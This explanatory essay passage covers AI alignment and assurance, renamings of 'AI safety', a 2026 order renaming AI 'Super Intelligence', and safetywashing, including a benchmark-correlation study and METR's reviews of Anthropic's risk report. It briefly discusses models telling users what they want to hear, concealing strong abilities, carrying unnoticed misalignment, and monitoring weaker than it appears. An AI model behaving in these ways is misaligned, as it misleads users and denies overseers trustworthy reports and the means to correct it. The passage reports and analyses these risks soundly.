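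The importer is pleased and lets the system answer the letters and place orders by itself. A new supplier then offers cheap timber from a protected forest. The importer would refuse it, but never thought to give an instruction about forests. A system with value alignment would refuse the offer because it follows the importer's values when no instruction applies. This requirement is harder to meet, and Krueger points out that nobody knows how closely a system's values would have to match its user's before it was safe to give the system a lot of power.

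Assurance is the problem of knowing whether either kind of alignment has succeeded. Suppose the importer checks 200 orders and finds nothing wrong. A system that made a bad order 1.5% of the time, independently on each occasion, would still have about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of passing that check. At 1,000 orders a year, it would make about 15 bad ones. This calculation assumes that later orders resemble the earlier ones and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Krueger thinks assurance may be much harder than alignment itself, because developers train AI systems by trial and error and can't simply read off what the systems want.

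He lists five confusions about alignment and says they all make the situation seem better than it is. People confuse alignment with assurance, intent alignment with value alignment, and partial alignment with complete alignment. They also suggest that current techniques will work on superintelligent systems and assume that solving alignment would be enough to prevent disaster. The last assumption ignores whose intentions a system serves. The importer's system, for example, could be perfectly aligned with a business that treats its suppliers badly.

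Krueger's claim holds for optimistic statements. If a company calls a chatbot "aligned" because it follows instructions, a customer who thinks this means it shares human values will trust it too much. But the same confusions can make pessimistic statements sound worse. A critic who confuses alignment with assurance may treat the absence of proof as evidence that a system has bad goals. Someone who treats alignment as all or nothing may call a model "misaligned" after one rude answer. And people who forget his distinction between goals and ability will count ordinary mistakes as alignment failures.

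So the bias probably comes less from the word than from who uses it. AI companies have a commercial reason to announce that their models are aligned, and their announcements reach many people. One could test this by collecting statements about alignment and checking which way each one misleads, but Krueger argues from experience and doesn't report a count.

### New names for old concerns

People who felt they had lost the term "AI safety" have tried several replacements. "Existential safety" adds the missing qualifier, much as a programmer might say "reviewed AI code". Some people online prefer the deliberately clumsy "AI notkilleveryoneism". Unlike Willison's opaque "lethal trifecta", it has a meaning that readers will almost certainly guess correctly. Companies and government ministries seem unlikely to use the name, which protects its meaning but limits how far it can spread.

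Adding a more modest qualifier may not be enough to make the meaning clear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that some researchers use "AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety" when they mean the safety of systems with broad human-level abilities or better. But at least one researcher uses it interchangeably with "AI safety", so a listener still can't assume the two terms mean different things.

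The term "AI security" seems to have had a different purpose. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. In 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss a wide range of concerns, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security". He doesn't name the UK institute, so his explanation may not apply to it. "Security" usually suggests protection against people who mean harm, so it doesn't fit a biased loan system or a car crash well. The new name may have narrowed what outsiders expect of the institute, regardless of what its staff study.

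### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This change did not require anyone to misunderstand a definition. Tony Thorne, who writes about language, asks in *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026) whether technology labels should depend on "consensus or decree".

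According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal departments and agencies must now use the new term in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order takes its definition of "Super Intelligence" from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This is the reverse of semantic diffusion because the order changes the word but keeps its definition.

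That is only true of artificial intelligence, however. "Superintelligence" was already a word, usually for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" now includes an email spam filter. Trump has therefore deliberately broadened the older term greatly in a single step. Only the space and the capital letters show which meaning a writer intends, and the two terms sound the same in speech.

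The government's new vocabulary is awkwardly timed, because politicians are arguing about superintelligence in the older sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the new vocabulary would mean banning all AI. Few people would misread Sanders so badly, but smaller misunderstandings are easier to miss. Wiley warns of complications if federal terms differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

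Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Yet Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names.

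The legal definition may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, which Congress would have to enact. People outside the executive branch can ignore the instruction. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it.

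## What is safetywashing, and can it be measured?

Safetywashing is presenting a product, an organisation or a piece of research as better for AI safety than it is. Nobody has to misunderstand a definition for this to happen, because a company can know exactly what "safety" means to its listeners and use the word for that reason, much as some Swedish managers exaggerated to job applicants how agile their teams were.

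### Where the word came from

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed the word by analogy with "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The post's first example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The post says the oil company Chevron spends little on the preserve but many millions on television advertisements about it. Another example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. The post suggests that these signs probably do a little good and that some hotels probably put them up sincerely, so the comparison with greenwashing includes cases where nobody lies.

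The author expected safetywashing to grow with the field of AI alignment, because more money and attention would give more people a reason to describe their projects as helpful. The post's only AI example is a new company that planned to train models to use every API (an interface that lets one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author thought the project would probably do harm, but knew the company only from its website. It is hard to accuse anyone of safetywashing without a similar guess about which work makes AI safer.

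The word may be older than the post. One commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, but gave no dated example. The post's author had searched for the word before writing and found little. Two groups may have coined it separately, since anyone who knows "greenwashing" could easily invent "safetywashing".

### What the label can hide

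A company can safetywash without making a false statement. It might choose the approach to safety that best suits its business and ignore the rest. It might set up a safety team and show it to journalists, but give it little power. Or it might answer questions about losing control of AI by describing its work to make chatbots less offensive.

Safetywashing might lead an engineer who wants to reduce the risks of AI to join a company that is adding to them, and it might lead the public to worry less than it should. A company that gets credit for safety with little effort also has less reason to do real safety work. The term "AI safety" may also lose meaning. If people mostly meet it in advertisements, they will learn its meaning there, so deliberate misuse by a few companies could leave many other people using the term loosely in good faith.

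### A test for safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to measure part of the problem in *Safetywashing*, a research paper with the same title as the LessWrong post. They studied benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. If a larger model automatically scores better on a "safety" benchmark, its developer can advertise an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety.

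They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then used principal component analysis to reduce each row to a single number. This method finds the weights for the 12 tests that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. These weights are the first principal component, PC₁, and the ability score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, its row of results multiplied by the weights and added up. The scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, down to at least −7.56, for a very small version of Qwen-1.5. They captured 70.8% of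 the variation in the table, so models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

The last step is to compare the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The last two models' ranks each differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × (5² − 1)), or 0.9.

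Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation and would write it as 90%. They flipped some of the safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also compared the safety scores with the computing power used in training, instead of with ability, and mostly found similar results.

### What the test found

About half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general ability. These are some of the results for chat models:

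| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
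| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and that the ability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They count any correlation below 40% as low.

The 67.5% figure is a slightly generous standard because it comes from comparing single tests with each other. The safety benchmarks were compared with a combined score, which is less affected by the quirks of any one test. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical ability test should correlate with it at roughly √0.708, or 84%. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench still come close to that. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, has a correlation of 62.1%, so it looks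 less like a pure ability test, although Ren and colleagues treat it as one.

Researchers have used MT-Bench as a test of alignment. It consists of questions for 80 conversations, and a language model grades the answers by criteria meant to match human preferences. People prefer correct and useful answers, so more capable models do better. Some models without chat training outscored many chat models. A high score is good evidence that a model is helpful, but little evidence of whether it would act against its operator if it had the chance.

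The results for ETHICS and sycophancy suggest a difference between knowing what is right and doing it. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A developer could therefore report higher ETHICS scores even as its models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowing and doing only tentatively, because their main complaint about the field is that it relies on plausible distinctions nobody has measured.

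The formula used to score a benchmark can matter as much as its questions. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in a simple yes-or-no version their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

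One case resembles Fowler's telephone game. BBQ, a test for social bias, has a set of ambiguous questions that can reveal a prejudice and a second set, included for comparison, in which the text supplies the answer. The second set has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the second set as a measure of safety. The benchmark's creators had clearly explained its purpose, but this written definition didn't prevent the mistake. Nothing in the paper shows that anyone at the company meant to mislead.

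### What a correlation can't tell us

A high correlation doesn't show that a benchmark's makers or users are dishonest. A test that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. Ren and colleagues group sycophancy with the "low" correlations in places, but its −66.8% is nearly as strong as the average correlation between ability tests, in the opposite direction. This negative correlation does show that a developer can't improve the sycophancy score just by building a more capable model.

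A benchmark that correlates with ability across models can still be useful for studying one model. If researchers apply a new safety technique to a single model and its TruthfulQA score rises, the model's size can't explain the change. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that benchmarks tend not to stay limited to this use once they become popular and developers compete for the top score. BBQ supports their argument, though it is only one example.

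They also assume that progress counts as safety progress only if it goes beyond what general improvement in models would bring anyway. This makes sense for deciding where to spend a safety budget, since a problem that disappears as models improve may not need the money. But a user who gets fewer false answers is better off whatever the cause, and someone who defines AI safety broadly as reducing harm could reasonably count that as safety progress.

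With only 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39% to meet the usual standard for statistical significance, so results just above and just below the 40% line are hard to tell apart. Many of the models belong to the same few families. All date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may differ for current models. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change. They suspect that ANLI, a language test built from questions that fooled earlier models, once measured something distinct from ability but no longer does.

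### From conduct to benchmarks

The LessWrong post used "safetywashing" for something people do. Ren and colleagues also use it for something a benchmark makes possible. They call one benchmark "highly liable" to safetywashing, and they say people can exploit the confusion about AI safety "intentionally or not". The word's meaning has therefore widened a little, though a reader can usually tell which sense Ren and colleagues mean.

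The study suggests three ways safetywashing can happen. Other researchers may accept a paper as safety work because a well-known safety team wrote it. Companies may report benchmarks whose scores rise with models' ability in order to look responsible, particularly under pressure from the public or regulators. Researchers may also describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants. All three are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how often any of them occurs.

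### Whose idea of safety?

Safetywashing is harder to identify than greenwashing, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers disagree about what would make AI safe. The term can therefore be used to attack anyone with a different view. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely might sincerely choose to work on preventing sexist chatbots or faulty medical diagnoses. That work makes AI safer in an ordinary sense, and it would be unfair to call it a pretence.

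People who use the word have conceded this danger, although they doubt that the right approach to the climate is as clear as the objection assumes. They would still distinguish the sincere researcher from one who finds the hard safety problems too difficult, works on bias instead and lets the public think it is the same work. But both researchers might publish the same paper, so an outsider would need to know what each had claimed about it, and to whom, to tell them apart.

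Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes almost the opposite accusation to the LessWrong post's. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he applies the term to the existential-risk agenda. He argues that the 2023 summit in Britain drew attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, and that companies' methods for making their most advanced ("frontier") models safer provide only a "safety veneer". In safety engineering, more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm depends on how people and other systems use it. He also thinks these models are too complex for anyone to fully understand and sign off, which makes them "unsafe-by-design".

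Dobbe's first point is strong, and it applies to any company that offers a benchmark score as proof that its product is safe. But it is hard to reconcile with his second. If safety depends on the whole system, a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe, and a badly understood model might be acceptable for suggesting film titles but not for prescribing drugs. He also compares OpenAI to a peanut company whose chief executive had contaminated products retested until the results came back negative. He offers this as a prediction of how AI companies might behave and gives no evidence that OpenAI had done it.

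### Checking a particular claim

One way to judge an organisation without first settling what "safety" means is to look at what its commitments cost it commercially. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, listed actions by the AI developer Anthropic that he thought were at odds with its concern for safety, including abandoning a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listing actions that had helped safety at a commercial cost, such as strict filters against biological misuse. Such actions are better evidence than slogans, which any company can adopt. But Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each item, and Mowshowitz thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company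 little choice.

A single claim is easier to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many settings but that nobody has noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

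METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, examined that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the outside.

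So the rating could be right even though the case for it was weak. The distinction matters, since a model that is safe only because it can't do much will become less safe as its capabilities improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor edits after its feedback.

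METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR had reviewed the same section of the previous report and issued that review in two versions (METR, 2026). The second version took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.
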